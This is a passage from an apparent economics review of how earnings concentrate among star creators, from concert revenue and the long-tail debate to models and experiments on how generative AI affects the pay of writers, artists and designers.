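| Share of concert revenue | 1982 | 2003 | 1987 | 2017 |
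|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent of performers | 26% | 56% | 40% | 60% |
| Next 4 percent | 36% | 28% | 35% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 38% | 16% | 25% | 15% |

In each pair of years, the top 1 percent gained share, while the acts just below them and everyone else lost it. Comparing 1982 with 2017 is riskier, because the jump in the top 1 percent's share from 26 to 40 percent between 1982 and 1987 may partly reflect a change in the data.

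Pollstar's coverage also grew over time, especially outside North America after 1996. If the newly covered acts were mostly small, adding them would by itself have raised the top 1 percent's share. The data leave out merchandise, sponsorship and ticket resale. They also leave out performers who play in bars and never report to Pollstar. Counting these performers would raise the top share above the figure in the table.

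Krueger argued that file sharing and CD copying raised bands' concert income by leading them to charge more for tickets. Copying didn't enlarge a band's live audience, because a concert hall has a fixed number of seats. In Krueger's account, bands once kept ticket prices low because concerts helped to sell albums. When recordings became easy to copy, album income fell and bands had less reason to hold prices down. *The Economics of Real Superstars* (Krueger, 2005) reports that the average concert price rose by 82 percent between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17 percent. In a speech, *Land of Hope and Dreams* (2013), Krueger quoted David Bowie's prediction that music would become "like running water or electricity" and that musicians would have to tour.

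Acts that were already popular gained the most from higher prices. By Econlib's count, 10 of the 15 highest-grossing tours of 2002 were by bands from the baby boomers' teenage years. Most musicians earned little from playing live. In a 2018 survey of 1,227 musicians, Krueger found that among those with any live income, the median ranged by genre from $4,000 in Christian music to $10,000 in jazz, blues and country. Most respondents were clients of MusiCares, a charity that helps musicians in difficulty, so the survey probably understates typical incomes.

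### The long-tail debate

Online shops made it possible to sell works that no physical shop had room for. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2003), in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, measured what this was worth to book buyers. Amazon published each book's sales rank but not its sales, so they used one publisher's figures to estimate how the two were related:

weekly sales ≈ 37,000 × rank^(−0.871)

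A book ranked 100th sold about 670 copies a week, and a book ranked 100,000th between one and two. A large bookshop stocked at most about 100,000 titles, while Amazon listed 2.3 million. By the formula, titles ranked below 100,000 made up 39 percent of Amazon's book sales. The economists estimated that access to these titles was worth $731 million to $1.03 billion to buyers in 2000, seven to ten times the gain from lower online prices.

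These benefits went mainly to readers and to the shop that could combine many small sales. By the same formula, a book ranked one millionth sold about 11 copies a year, which earned its author $22 at a royalty of $2 a copy. The formula assumes that sales fall at the same rate throughout the list. In 2010 the same economists used a more flexible curve and found that sales fell faster among the most obscure titles. They estimated that titles ranked below 100,000 made up about 37 percent of sales in 2008.

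Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, turned the idea into a prediction about the whole culture in a 2004 article and the book *The Long Tail* (2006). He argued that hits dominated partly because shelves, cinema screens and radio hours were scarce. Once a catalogue could hold everything, and search and recommendations could help people explore it, buyers would find that their tastes were less mainstream than they had thought, and sales would shift from hits toward niches.

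Anita Elberse, a Harvard Business School professor, found little sign that demand was moving from hits to obscure titles in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008). On the music service Rhapsody, which offered more than a million tracks, the top 10 percent of tracks received 78 percent of plays and the top 1 percent received 32 percent. Of the 3.9 million digital tracks that sold at least one copy in the United States in 2007, 24 percent sold only one and 91 percent sold fewer than 100. Elberse also studied video sales from 2000 to 2005 with Felix Oberholzer-Gee. The number of titles selling only a few copies a week nearly doubled, but the number selling none in a given week quadrupled, and the number of titles making up the top tenth of sales fell by more than half.

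Elberse offered an explanation that the sociologist William McPhee had developed in the 1960s. Occasional customers mostly know the hits. The people who find obscure works are heavy consumers who also buy the hits, and they often like the obscure works less. Customers of an Australian film rental service rated little-known films lower than popular ones.

Anderson replied that Elberse had measured the tail wrongly. The top tenth of a million tracks is 100,000 tracks, more than the 60,000 in a shop with 5,000 albums of 12 tracks each. On Elberse's own figures, 22 percent of Rhapsody's plays went to tracks outside the top 100,000, many of which no ordinary record shop would have carried. Anderson's definition suits the question of whether people use the larger catalogue, and they do. For earnings, Elberse's evidence matters more, because the extra sales were spread over so many works that few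 creators could live on them. Krueger took a similar view of music, writing in an extract in Outlook Business' *Scaling peaks* that the long tail is "long and lonely" and the middle has dropped out.

### More entry and unpredictable quality

Digital tools also made recording and releasing music much cheaper, and the number of new albums roughly tripled between 2000 and 2008. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, argued that the additional albums, which record companies would previously have rejected, are sure to be worse than the rest only if companies can predict which albums people will like.

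Suppose musicians could make 3,000 albums, of which 30 would be hits, and the industry can afford to release 1,000. If companies know which ones will be hits, they release all 30, and tripling the number of releases adds only albums that few people want. If they can't tell, they release about 10 of the hits by chance, and tripling the number of releases adds the other 20. Real companies are somewhere in between, because an artist's past sales and the sound of a demo tell them a little. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated that, with realistic forecasts, tripling the number of releases brought nearly 20 times as much benefit as it would have if everyone had known the hits in advance.

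Listeners can gain from having more albums to choose from even if average quality stays the same. Suppose listeners' ratings of albums follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Among 1,000 albums, the tenth best scores about 135. Among 3,000, it scores about 141. Listeners mostly play the best albums they can find, so they gain even if they never hear the rest. But they need some way of finding those albums, and the calculation leaves out the time and effort that takes.

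Musicians as a group can earn less even as listeners benefit. American record industry revenue fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2008, largely because of file sharing. If new albums received a constant share of that revenue, the average income from a new album fell by more than three-quarters. This is called dilution, a fall in earnings per work that happens when the number of works grows faster than the money spent on them. When releasing music is cheap, some of the new hits also come from people a record company would have turned away. They take listeners from established musicians, so the stars can change while earnings remain just as unequal.

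### Cheaper reach and cheaper making

Television and streaming cut the cost of reaching an audience, but entertainers still had to perform and songwriters still had to write. Generative AI cuts the cost of making the work but does little for distribution, because sending another copy of a song or novel already cost almost nothing. AI can't help a popular novelist reach many more readers, but the novelist may face many more competing novels.

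Cheap home recording is the nearest precedent, since it also lowered the cost of making a work. But the additional albums came from additional musicians, who differed as much as people do. AI output will produce new hits in the same way only if its quality varies enough. Suppose a million generated songs have the same average rating as human albums, 100, but a standard deviation of 5. The tenth best song scores about 121, below the 135 of the tenth best among 1,000 human albums. The same question about variation applies to AI-written books.

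Koenig writes in *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (American Economic Association, 2023) that superstar effects depend on talent that is hard to replace. Commodity creative work, such as writing a shop's product descriptions, rarely calls for such talent. Television did not make those descriptions cheaper to write, but generative AI does, so it affects people who were largely unaffected by earlier changes in distribution.

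## What theory predicts when machines supply adequate work for almost nothing

Rosen's formula can also show what happens when adequate work becomes free. The calculation below continues the earlier example. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from Rosen or any study of AI.

### A free product in Rosen's market

In the example, each work takes up time worth 0.5 to the buyer, and buyers give up v = 1 in money and time together for each unit of quality. A work of quality z therefore sells for z − 0.5. Now suppose a machine supplies unlimited free works of quality 0.625. Each still takes up time worth 0.5, so buyers give up 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 per unit of quality. They will not give up more than that for human work, so v falls to 0.8 and the price of a human work of quality z falls to 0.8z − 0.5.

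| Talent | Price before | Price after | Earnings before | Earnings after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | −100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.045 | −64% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.125 | 0.605 | −46% |

Sellers with talent of 0.625 or less earn nothing. A seller of talent 2 earns about 13 times as much as a seller of talent 1, up from nine times. In a market with one seller of talent 2 and ten of talent 1, the star's share of all earnings rises from 47 to 57 percent, even though the star's income almost halves. No amount of talent gives full protection, because even for a very great star, price and audience each fall by about a fifth, which cuts earnings by 36 percent.

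In the earlier example of cheaper distribution, v also fell to 0.8, but the cost of reaching an audience halved, so the star was better off.

The damage depends heavily on how good the machine is:

| Machine quality | Earnings at talent 1 | Earnings at talent 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.125 | 1.125 | 9 |
| 0.625 | 0.045 | 0.605 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.281 | 36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | |

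A machine of quality 0.5 or less changes nothing, because its works are not worth the time they take. Above 0.5, each improvement pushes more people out and widens the gap among those who remain.

In this example, freelancers who do hired work lose less than sellers of copies, provided they stay fully booked. Only their fees fall, whereas sellers of copies face both lower prices and a smaller audience. The fee falls by 40 percent for a freelancer of talent 1 and by 27 percent for one of talent 2.

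### What the result depends on

The star's loss comes from the assumption that buyers will trade quality against quantity. A novel of quality 2 now sells for 1.1 and takes time worth 0.5, for a total of 1.6. A reader could get the same total quality from 3.2 free machine novels, which would take time worth 1.6. Perri (2014) points out in *Substitution and Superstars* that Rosen's model does not need works to be imperfect substitutes, and that talented sellers earn disproportionately more because they produce more. But few readers would accept three dull novels in place of one they love.

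Suppose instead that each buyer wants exactly one work, at the same prices as before. The free product leaves a buyer 0.125 better off than buying nothing (0.625 in quality minus 0.5 in time), so every human seller must cut prices by 0.125 to compete. The seller of talent 1 loses 44 percent of earnings and the seller of talent 2 loses 16 percent. The seller of talent 2 still earns about 13 times as much as the seller of talent 1, because in both versions human work of the machine's quality sells for nothing. The widening gap therefore depends less on the model's assumptions than the star's large loss does.

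The example also assumes that a machine-made work takes no more of the buyer's time than a human one. If readers need a quarter more time to find a decent machine novel among the bad ones, a unit of machine quality costs 0.625/0.625 = 1 and human sellers lose nothing. A flood of poor output can add this search time, although it may also make human work harder to find.

Buyers in the example care only about quality. Stars who keep their audience because they are widely known, as in Adler's theory, would lose little unless machine-made works became hits themselves.

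Finally, the example holds the quality of each person's work fixed, although people could use the machine to improve it. If the machine raised the quality of the weaker seller's work from 1 to 1.25 and did nothing for the star, the weaker seller would earn 0.125, the same as before the machine arrived. Several economists have modeled this kind of help.

### Simpler tasks and who keeps the gain

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, distinguish three ways AI can affect a task: it can make people faster at it, take it over, or simplify it by lowering the skill it requires. Simplification helps weaker workers more, since stronger ones already had the skill.

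Althoff and Reichardt's model covers the whole American labour market. Workers choose occupations, learn on the job and move when wages change. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model with career data from a long-running national survey, and used language models to rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task. They measured inequality by the 90–10 ratio, the wage of someone who earns more than 90 percent of workers divided by that of someone who earns more than only 10 percent.

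In the scenario of moderate AI progress, the 90–10 wage ratio falls by 24 percent, so a ratio of 5 would become 3.8. Average wages rise by 28 percent. Simplification causes most of the fall in the ratio, while automation and faster work cause most of the wage growth. Verbal skills lose the most value, which is bad for writers. The occupations that gain the most workers often have the largest falls in relative wages. People also learn less from simpler tasks, so average skill declines over time.

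These results assume that everyone uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt added the costs of adopting it, which are higher for less skilled workers, the 90–10 ratio fell by 15 percent and average wages rose by only 0.3 percent. The ratio also leaves out the top 1 percent, and nobody in the model sells one work to many buyers. The prediction therefore applies to hired work and has little to do with stars.

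Workers benefit from simplification in this model because labour markets are perfectly competitive, so a worker who produces more earns more. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) start from a similar change in *The Commoditization of Labor* but reach a gloomier result. They study labour commoditisation, which makes workers interchangeable to buyers, so that price matters more and skill less. They built the model with fast-food restaurants, warehouses and call centres in mind, not AI.

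In their model, a job consists of many tasks. The firm's technology determines the result of the standardised tasks, and the worker's own ability determines the rest. If a is the standardised fraction, then

output = (quality of the firm's technology)^a × (worker's ability)^(1−a)

A worker who is twice as able as another produces twice as much when a = 0, 41 percent more when a = 0.5, and only 7 percent more when a = 0.9. Workers still perform every task, which distinguishes commoditisation from automation. But the firm no longer cares much whom it hires, so it can fill a vacancy quickly and has less reason to offer high pay.

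Fukui and colleagues calibrated the model to match the growth of American firms with more than 10,000 employees since 1980. In the model, these firms raise the standardised fraction from 0.5 to about 0.63. Their output per worker rises by more than 25 percent, while their wages fall by about 8 percent and their hiring costs by nearly 40 percent. Workers also find jobs more easily.

Wages fall in the model only if a job keeps its value to the employer while it is unfilled. When Fukui and colleagues removed that value, the main results reversed, and standardisation lowered output per worker and raised the share that went to workers. The results also depend on differences between firms. If all firms are alike and standardise equally, workers keep the same share of output, because they too can easily find another job.

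Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, adds that simpler jobs may increase staff turnover, a cost the model omits, and that replacing people may remain expensive. Kim also asks for direct evidence that large firms have standardised more. Better working conditions or closer monitoring could also explain why the pay gap between large and small firms has narrowed.

Only part of this carries over to creative work. The employer in the model resembles a publisher that regularly commissions covers, not a bakery that buys one logo. AI companies also sell the same tools to every client, which is closer to the case where all firms standardise together. Still, clients who can get an acceptable result from any bidder have little reason to pay for a better one, and Upwork's records of bids and hires can be used to test this directly.

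### Easier entry into an occupation

If a tool makes a job easier, more people can do it. In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) estimated how many more workers would qualify for each of 923 American occupations if they had a capable AI assistant. They based the estimates on language models' answers about how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires with and without the assistant.

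In their model, productivity gains raise wages, while newly qualified workers make expertise less scarce and pull wages down. Occupations in the upper middle get large productivity gains but also many new competitors. At the very top, productivity gains are larger still and few newcomers enter, because hardly anyone is close to qualifying. At the bottom, wages rise a little as some workers leave for better jobs.

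In Hosseini and Lichtinger's basic model, the effect of productivity gains outweighs that of simplifying work, and inequality between occupations rises overall. Althoff and Reichardt find that productivity gains barely affect inequality, so the overall effect depends on simplification. The models differ on whether AI will speed up experts' work much more than everyone else's.

In another version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, where people need time to retrain, easier entry on its own reduces inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, with about 80 percent of the reduction coming within nine years. They did not model how fast people adopt AI. Their results concern differences between occupations, so they cannot be used to predict whether the earnings gap between a star illustrator and other illustrators will widen.

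When work is sold in copies, easier entry brings more works as well as more workers. A newcomer who illustrates a children's book with AI may sell 20 copies, which hardly affects any established author, but a hundred thousand such newcomers could dilute established authors' sales.

### Assistants and autonomous agents

An AI system that answers a copywriter's questions affects pay differently from one that writes the copy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) models this difference. In the model, people work on problems of varying difficulty, and someone with knowledge 0.6 can solve 60 percent of them alone. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems and ask for help when they get stuck. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who only help. An advertising agency is similar when junior copywriters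 write the drafts and a creative director helps with the hard briefs.

Firms can then rent AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can both attempt problems and help, while assisting agents can only help. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

The table gives the change in pay compared with an economy without AI. The figures come from solving the model with the values Ide and Talamàs use in their diagrams, in which human knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and giving help takes half as long as attempting a problem. Basic AI has knowledge 0.425 and advanced AI 0.85.

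| Type of AI | Least knowledgeable person | Person at the AI's own level | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, basic | −25% | −26% | +27% |
| Autonomous, advanced | +19% | −15% | +27% |
| Assisting, basic | +19% | +2% | −1% |
| Assisting, advanced | +138% | −9% | −22% |

Basic autonomous AI competes with human workers and draws the best solvers away to supervise AI agents, so the remaining workers get help from less able ones. Once the AI is advanced, the least knowledgeable people gain because they can get expert help cheaply. Anyone whose knowledge equals an autonomous AI's always loses, because firms can rent the AI as a perfect substitute.

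AI that can only assist people narrows the earnings gap. Because it can't produce anything alone, much of its capacity sits idle and its help is free. Someone who knows nothing then earns as much as the AI's knowledge allows, while experts' advice loses part of its value. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

Ide and Talamàs describe two exceptions. If AI knows as much as the best human, the most knowledgeable people lose as well. If there is more computing power than useful work for it, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. The second exception may fit commodity creative work better than the main model, because a shop needs a limited number of product descriptions.

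Garicano (2025), in the conference talk *AI and the Future of Talent*, applies this framework to superstars by treating AI as a new form of joint consumption, in which one expert's judgement can guide a great deal of machine work. An art director could then serve many more clients. For autonomous AI with expert knowledge, Garicano predicts mass displacement. This is bleaker than the gains at both ends in the table because it assumes that AI is better than people at most tasks and that computing power is abundant.

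Garicano also worries that AI may take over the routine work juniors have traditionally done in exchange for training. In a model he built with Luis Rayo, apprenticeships are safe only if an expert using AI is worth more than about 2.7 times as much as the AI alone. In MacDonald's model, newcomers likewise accept low pay for the chance to prove themselves, but someone must hire them first.

### A missing middle and a longer tail

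In the Rosen illustration, people whose talent is just above the machine's level still earn something. Suppose, though, that anyone who earns less than 0.02 leaves for other work. The weakest remaining seller then has talent 0.7 before the machine arrives and 0.875 afterwards. The machine supplies quality 0.625, and nobody makes work of quality between that and 0.875. People could still make work slightly better than the machine's, but they would earn too little from it to stay.

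Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, predict a similar gap. In their model, creators can work by hand, at a cost that rises steeply with quality, or use AI, which costs little but cannot exceed a fixed quality. The least skilled creators leave the market, the next group sells AI output, and the most skilled continue to work by hand. This leaves a gap just above the AI's maximum quality, which Zhang and Zhang call the "middle-class hollow".

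The split between people who leave and people who use AI does not follow from the model's assumptions. If AI makes everyone's output the same, skill has no effect on the profit from using it, so using it is profitable either for all the less skilled creators or for none of them. If anyone can sell the same output, competition should also push that profit toward zero, and AI users would earn little more than the people who left.

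Zhang and Zhang also simulated a market with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. Human creators' incomes collapsed, then partly recovered as the survivors moved from technical execution to more original work. This partial survival is not evidence about real markets, because Zhang and Zhang chose settings under which some creators would survive and others would not. Their model also includes "information pollution", a harm to every consumer that grows with the amount of AI content. If consumers mind it enough, cheaper AI can make society worse off even though prices fall.

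Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, predicts both more concentration at the top and a longer tail. In the model, a work's traffic is proportional to its quality raised to a power. If the power is 2, a work twice as good gets four times the traffic. Zhang argues that AI adds high-quality content, which attracts traffic to the top, while lower costs let more niche creators take part. Both could happen, but the traffic formula has no term for AI, so the concentration comes largely from the assumption about how platforms reward quality.

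If popularity brings more popularity, a larger supply of works need not change who gets the attention. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025), a study of earnings on the membership site Patreon, concludes that AI may make it easier to become a creator, but that inequality will persist unless the platforms' algorithms distribute attention differently. This is close to Adler's view of stardom, with a recommendation system in place of conversation among friends.

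### When cheap production raises demand for people

Lower prices can also lead buyers to order more. Suppose a designer charges $50 an hour and takes ten hours to make a poster. AI then does six hours of the work, and the price falls from $500 to $200. The designer now needs to sell 2.5 times as many posters to work the same number of hours. Whether that happens depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With a constant elasticity of 1, poster sales rise to 2.5 times their old level and hours stay the same. At 1.5, sales nearly quadruple and hours rise by 58 percent. At 0.5, sales rise by about 60 percent and hours fall by 37 percent.

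Korinek and Ng (2017), in *The Macroeconomics of Superstars*, call the extra demand the output scale effect. The superstars in their model are companies, such as online travel agencies, that own a digital innovation that automates part of an industry's work. If the saving is small, the owner sets a price just below that of the old producers and keeps the difference as profit. Workers then lose hours, and buyers purchase no more than before. The owner cuts the price further only when the automated share of the work exceeds 1 divided by the elasticity, or half the work at an elasticity of 2. If everyone could use the innovation freely, the superstar profits would disappear. Generating text and images for a few cents comes close to that case, so buyers probably receive much of the saving.

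Elastic demand is more plausible for commissioned work than for work sold as copies. Many small businesses have never commissioned a poster and might do so at $200. But people have limited time to read and listen, so lower prices are less likely to make them read or listen more. Even for commissioned work, lower prices help designers only while clients still need them for part of the job.

Buyers may also keep paying for human work even when machines do it equally well. *Creative destruction* (2026), an experimental study of competition between people and AI, distinguishes two reasons a human role might last. People may help make better products, or consumers may want human-made products for their own sake. The second reason creates a human premium, meaning that buyers prefer a work or pay more for it when they believe a person made it.

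If buyers in the Rosen illustration valued human work as though it were 25 percent better, this human premium would cancel the effect of the machine. A work of quality 1 would count as 1.25 and sell for 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.5, its old price. With a premium of 10 percent, the seller of talent 1 would lose 42 percent of earnings instead of 64, and the seller of talent 2 would lose 29 percent instead of 46. Experiments have measured the premium for particular kinds of work. It should be smallest for commodity creative work.

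### Predictions to set against the evidence

These mechanisms can operate at the same time in different markets or on the same platform. One client may replace a copywriter with an autonomous system, while another hires a cheaper copywriter who uses AI as an assistant. The predictions differ most clearly for freelancers. Simplification, commoditisation and assisting AI all imply a narrower gap between stronger and weaker workers, whereas the free machine product and basic autonomous AI imply a wider one. For stars, the predictions differ more on income than on share.

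In the table, the middle means creators who make a modest living between the stars and the long tail.

| Mechanism | Stars | Middle | Freelancers | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free machine work in Rosen's market | Lower income, larger share | Large losses | Lower fees, with the weakest losing most | Earnings fall to nothing |
| Popularity as in Adler's theory | Little change | Safer with an established following | No protection | Remains obscure |
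| Labour commoditisation | No prediction | No prediction | Easier to find work, lower pay, skill counts for less | No prediction |
| Simplification | No prediction | Verbal skill loses value | Weaker workers gain on stronger ones | Gains for hired workers who adopt AI |
| Easier entry | Protected by scarce expertise | More competitors | More competitors, especially in well-paid work | Many new entrants, dilution |
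| Autonomous AI | Experts gain | Losses near the AI's own level | Weaker workers lose if AI is basic and gain if it is advanced | Same as for weaker freelancers |
| Assisting AI | Experts lose some of their advantage | Small gains or losses | Weakest gain most | Gains for hired workers |
| Hollow middle | Larger share | Shrinks just above machine quality | Mid-priced work disappears | More works, little income each |
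| Elastic demand | No prediction | Gains if buyers still need people | More hours if orders grow fast enough | Some new work |
| Human premium | Largest protection if fans value the person | Partial protection | Little protection in commodity work | Little protection without known authorship |

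## Controlled experiments on quality, popularity and the value of human authorship

Some of these predictions depend on questions researchers can test without waiting for a market to change, such as whether AI helps weaker creators more than stronger ones and whether buyers pay extra for human work. Experiments randomly assign who gets an AI tool or sees a particular label, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the tool or label.

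### Does AI help weaker creators more?

In the best-known early experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40 percent less time, and their work scored 18 percent higher. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), the gap between workers also shrank, an effect economists call compression.

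Narrowing the gap in quality between writers does not necessarily narrow the gap in their pay. Suppose clients pay $300 for good copy and $200 for passable copy, and AI makes everyone's copy good. The weaker writer's fee could rise to $300, or competition could push the stronger writer's down to $200 or less. Noy and Zhang paid their participants themselves, so no client had to choose between writers. Zhang told MIT News that it was still important to find out whether such tools would raise the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earn a lot.

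A 2024 experiment on fiction by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar pattern. AI suggestions made stories more enjoyable and creative, especially those of less creative writers, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025). The most creative writers gained nothing or did worse. The stories also became more alike, which is bad for people who sell copies because readers have no reason to pay more for a story they find interchangeable with another.

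The same review describes an experiment in which AI acted either as a ghostwriter, which wrote a draft, or as a sounding board, which gave only feedback. The ghostwriter lowered the quality of stronger writers' work because they stayed too close to its draft. The sounding board helped weaker writers and did not harm stronger ones.

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports a laboratory experiment in which AI made all designers more creative while they were looking for ideas. When they turned the ideas into finished designs, AI still helped the less expert designers. The experts became no more creative and worked much less efficiently, because the AI's way of working clashed with their own. A field experiment with professional designers supported this explanation.

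Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists in China to illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each picture. For the second picture, 168 of the artists could use an image generator, while the other 51 worked without one both times. Experts scored the pictures without knowing who had used AI.

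The artists with the lowest scores on the first picture gained the most from AI, but the differences between skill groups could be due to chance. The correlation between each artist's two scores gives slightly stronger evidence. It was 0.43 among artists who never had AI, meaning that those who did well the first time tended to do well again, but only 0.13 among artists who used AI. By a rough test, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. The artists also chose whether to use the tool, so the comparison is only suggestive.

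A lower correlation means that AI reshuffled the ranking, which can happen without narrowing the spread of scores. Reshuffling could still affect careers. In MacDonald's model, performers with good reviews earn more because one good show predicts another. If an illustrator's past pictures no longer predict the next one, a strong portfolio is worth less. An experiment with two pictures drawn on one day can't show whether clients would eventually value portfolios less.

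Artistic skill still matters when everyone uses the same AI tool. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025) compared 50 professional artists with a demographically similar group of laypeople using the same image generator. The artists copied pictures more accurately and had more varied ideas. Because nobody worked without AI, the experiment can't show whether AI narrowed the gap between the groups. None of the experiments described here found that AI helped stronger creators more than weaker ones.

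### Can readers tell, and which do they prefer?

The $81 price for a novel's worth of text comes from an experiment that tested whether AI can match trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. AI models followed the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

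The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. In each comparison, they saw one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they thought was better. The table shows the share of comparisons in which they picked the AI excerpt.

| | Writing quality, expert readers | Writing quality, general readers | Closeness to the author's style, expert readers | Closeness to the author's style, general readers |
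|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions only | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

The percentages in the first row are converted from the published odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. For example, the experts' odds ratio for style after fine-tuning was 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt (74 to 26) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74).

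Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that the experts had disliked. It also made the text harder for software to identify as AI-generated. The detection program Pangram flagged 97 percent of the excerpts from models given only instructions, but 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. Such software may therefore miss much of the undisclosed AI text in books on sale.

Fine-tuning on the most expensive author cost 11 times as much as on the cheapest, because there was more text to train on, but readers' preference for AI writing did not grow with the amount of text.

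Readers compared the AI excerpts with trained writers' imitations, not with the famous authors' own prose, so the quality test is better evidence about people who might be hired to imitate famous authors than about the famous authors themselves. The human writers worked from 20 samples, while the fine-tuned models had whole books. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so the second row is based on 30 AI excerpts. The models date from 2024, and the experts' dislike of text from models given only instructions may not apply to newer ones.

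General readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08 for the models with instructions only and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts. Either many general readers were close to guessing or their tastes differ widely, and only varied tastes would leave room for many kinds of writer.

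Experiments with whole stories have given similar results. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 people to read six short stories, each labeled, correctly or incorrectly, as written by a person or an AI. Readers rated the AI stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They liked the AI stories most when they believed a person had written them.

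John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann used newer models and real money in *Creative destruction*, three studies from the summer of 2026 with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed simple computer games by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent. Another model wrote a single message to the same agent without human help. Consumers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version. A computer drew a random price, and consumers bought the game if the price was below their figure, so they had no reason to give a false one.

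In the first study, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. The gap was 0.31 standard deviations, so if offers followed a bell curve, the average AI game would draw a higher offer than about 62 percent of the human ones. In the later studies, the AI's games also drew higher offers than games by 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators, by 0.16 standard deviations. Consumers rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished. They could not tell which games were made by people, putting the chance at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human ones.

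The professionals' games scored only about 0.13 standard deviations higher than the amateurs' on a combined index of quality. Professionals had little chance to use their skills in three short messages, and they wrote only 89 words per game, compared with 235 for the AI. The result shows that people add little when they are limited to brief instructions, but the experiment did not test what a game designer could do in a month.

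Cheaply made songs or novels can include hits only if their quality varies enough. Conlon and Schwardmann compared games designed by hundreds of different people with games from one model given the same prompt each time. Despite the variety of human designers, no small group of their games beat all of the AI's, and the AI's games were better at every tenth of the distribution except the lowest. But earnings in superstar markets depend on works much rarer than the best tenth of a few hundred games, and Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether their results apply to music or books.

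The experiment also leaves out market prices, because each consumer valued each game separately and the producer received whatever the consumer offered. A producer who earned 37 cents would have earned the same without the AI. In an open market, anyone could generate AI games for very little, and competition would push their price toward zero. A buyer who valued the human game 10 cents less than the AI game would then choose the AI game even if the human game were free.

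### Do people pay more for work they believe a person made?

Researchers usually measure the human premium by showing people the same work under different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 such experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it, mainly because it seemed less authentic. Ratings fell by 6.2 percent on average, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Sears and Weisberg found a lead of about the same size for AI stories, so an honest label might roughly cancel that lead in readers' ratings.

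Labels have similar effects on ratings of paintings, music and news headlines, according to the survey of earlier work in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). But such experiments don't show what people assume when there is no label. According to the paper's subtitle, when people love AI-generated art, "they think a human made it". An unlabelled AI picture that people like may therefore receive the human premium too.

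In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people act on this preference. They told 654 Americans that they would read a story representative of the work of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, but the story was written by GPT-4 in Brown's style. They told half of the participants that GPT-4 had written it and let the others believe that Brown had.

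The researchers stopped the story halfway and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing, to see the ending. The design again used random prices, so readers had a reason to answer honestly. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest differences in authenticity and literary merit. But the two groups' average offers, about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents, and the time they were willing to work was almost the same. Readers who knew about the AI also spent almost as long on the story as the other group.

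About 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for a story written by a human, mostly because they found human writing more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Among these participants, those who saw the story labeled as AI-written rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who saw it labeled as human-written, but offered about as much money for it.

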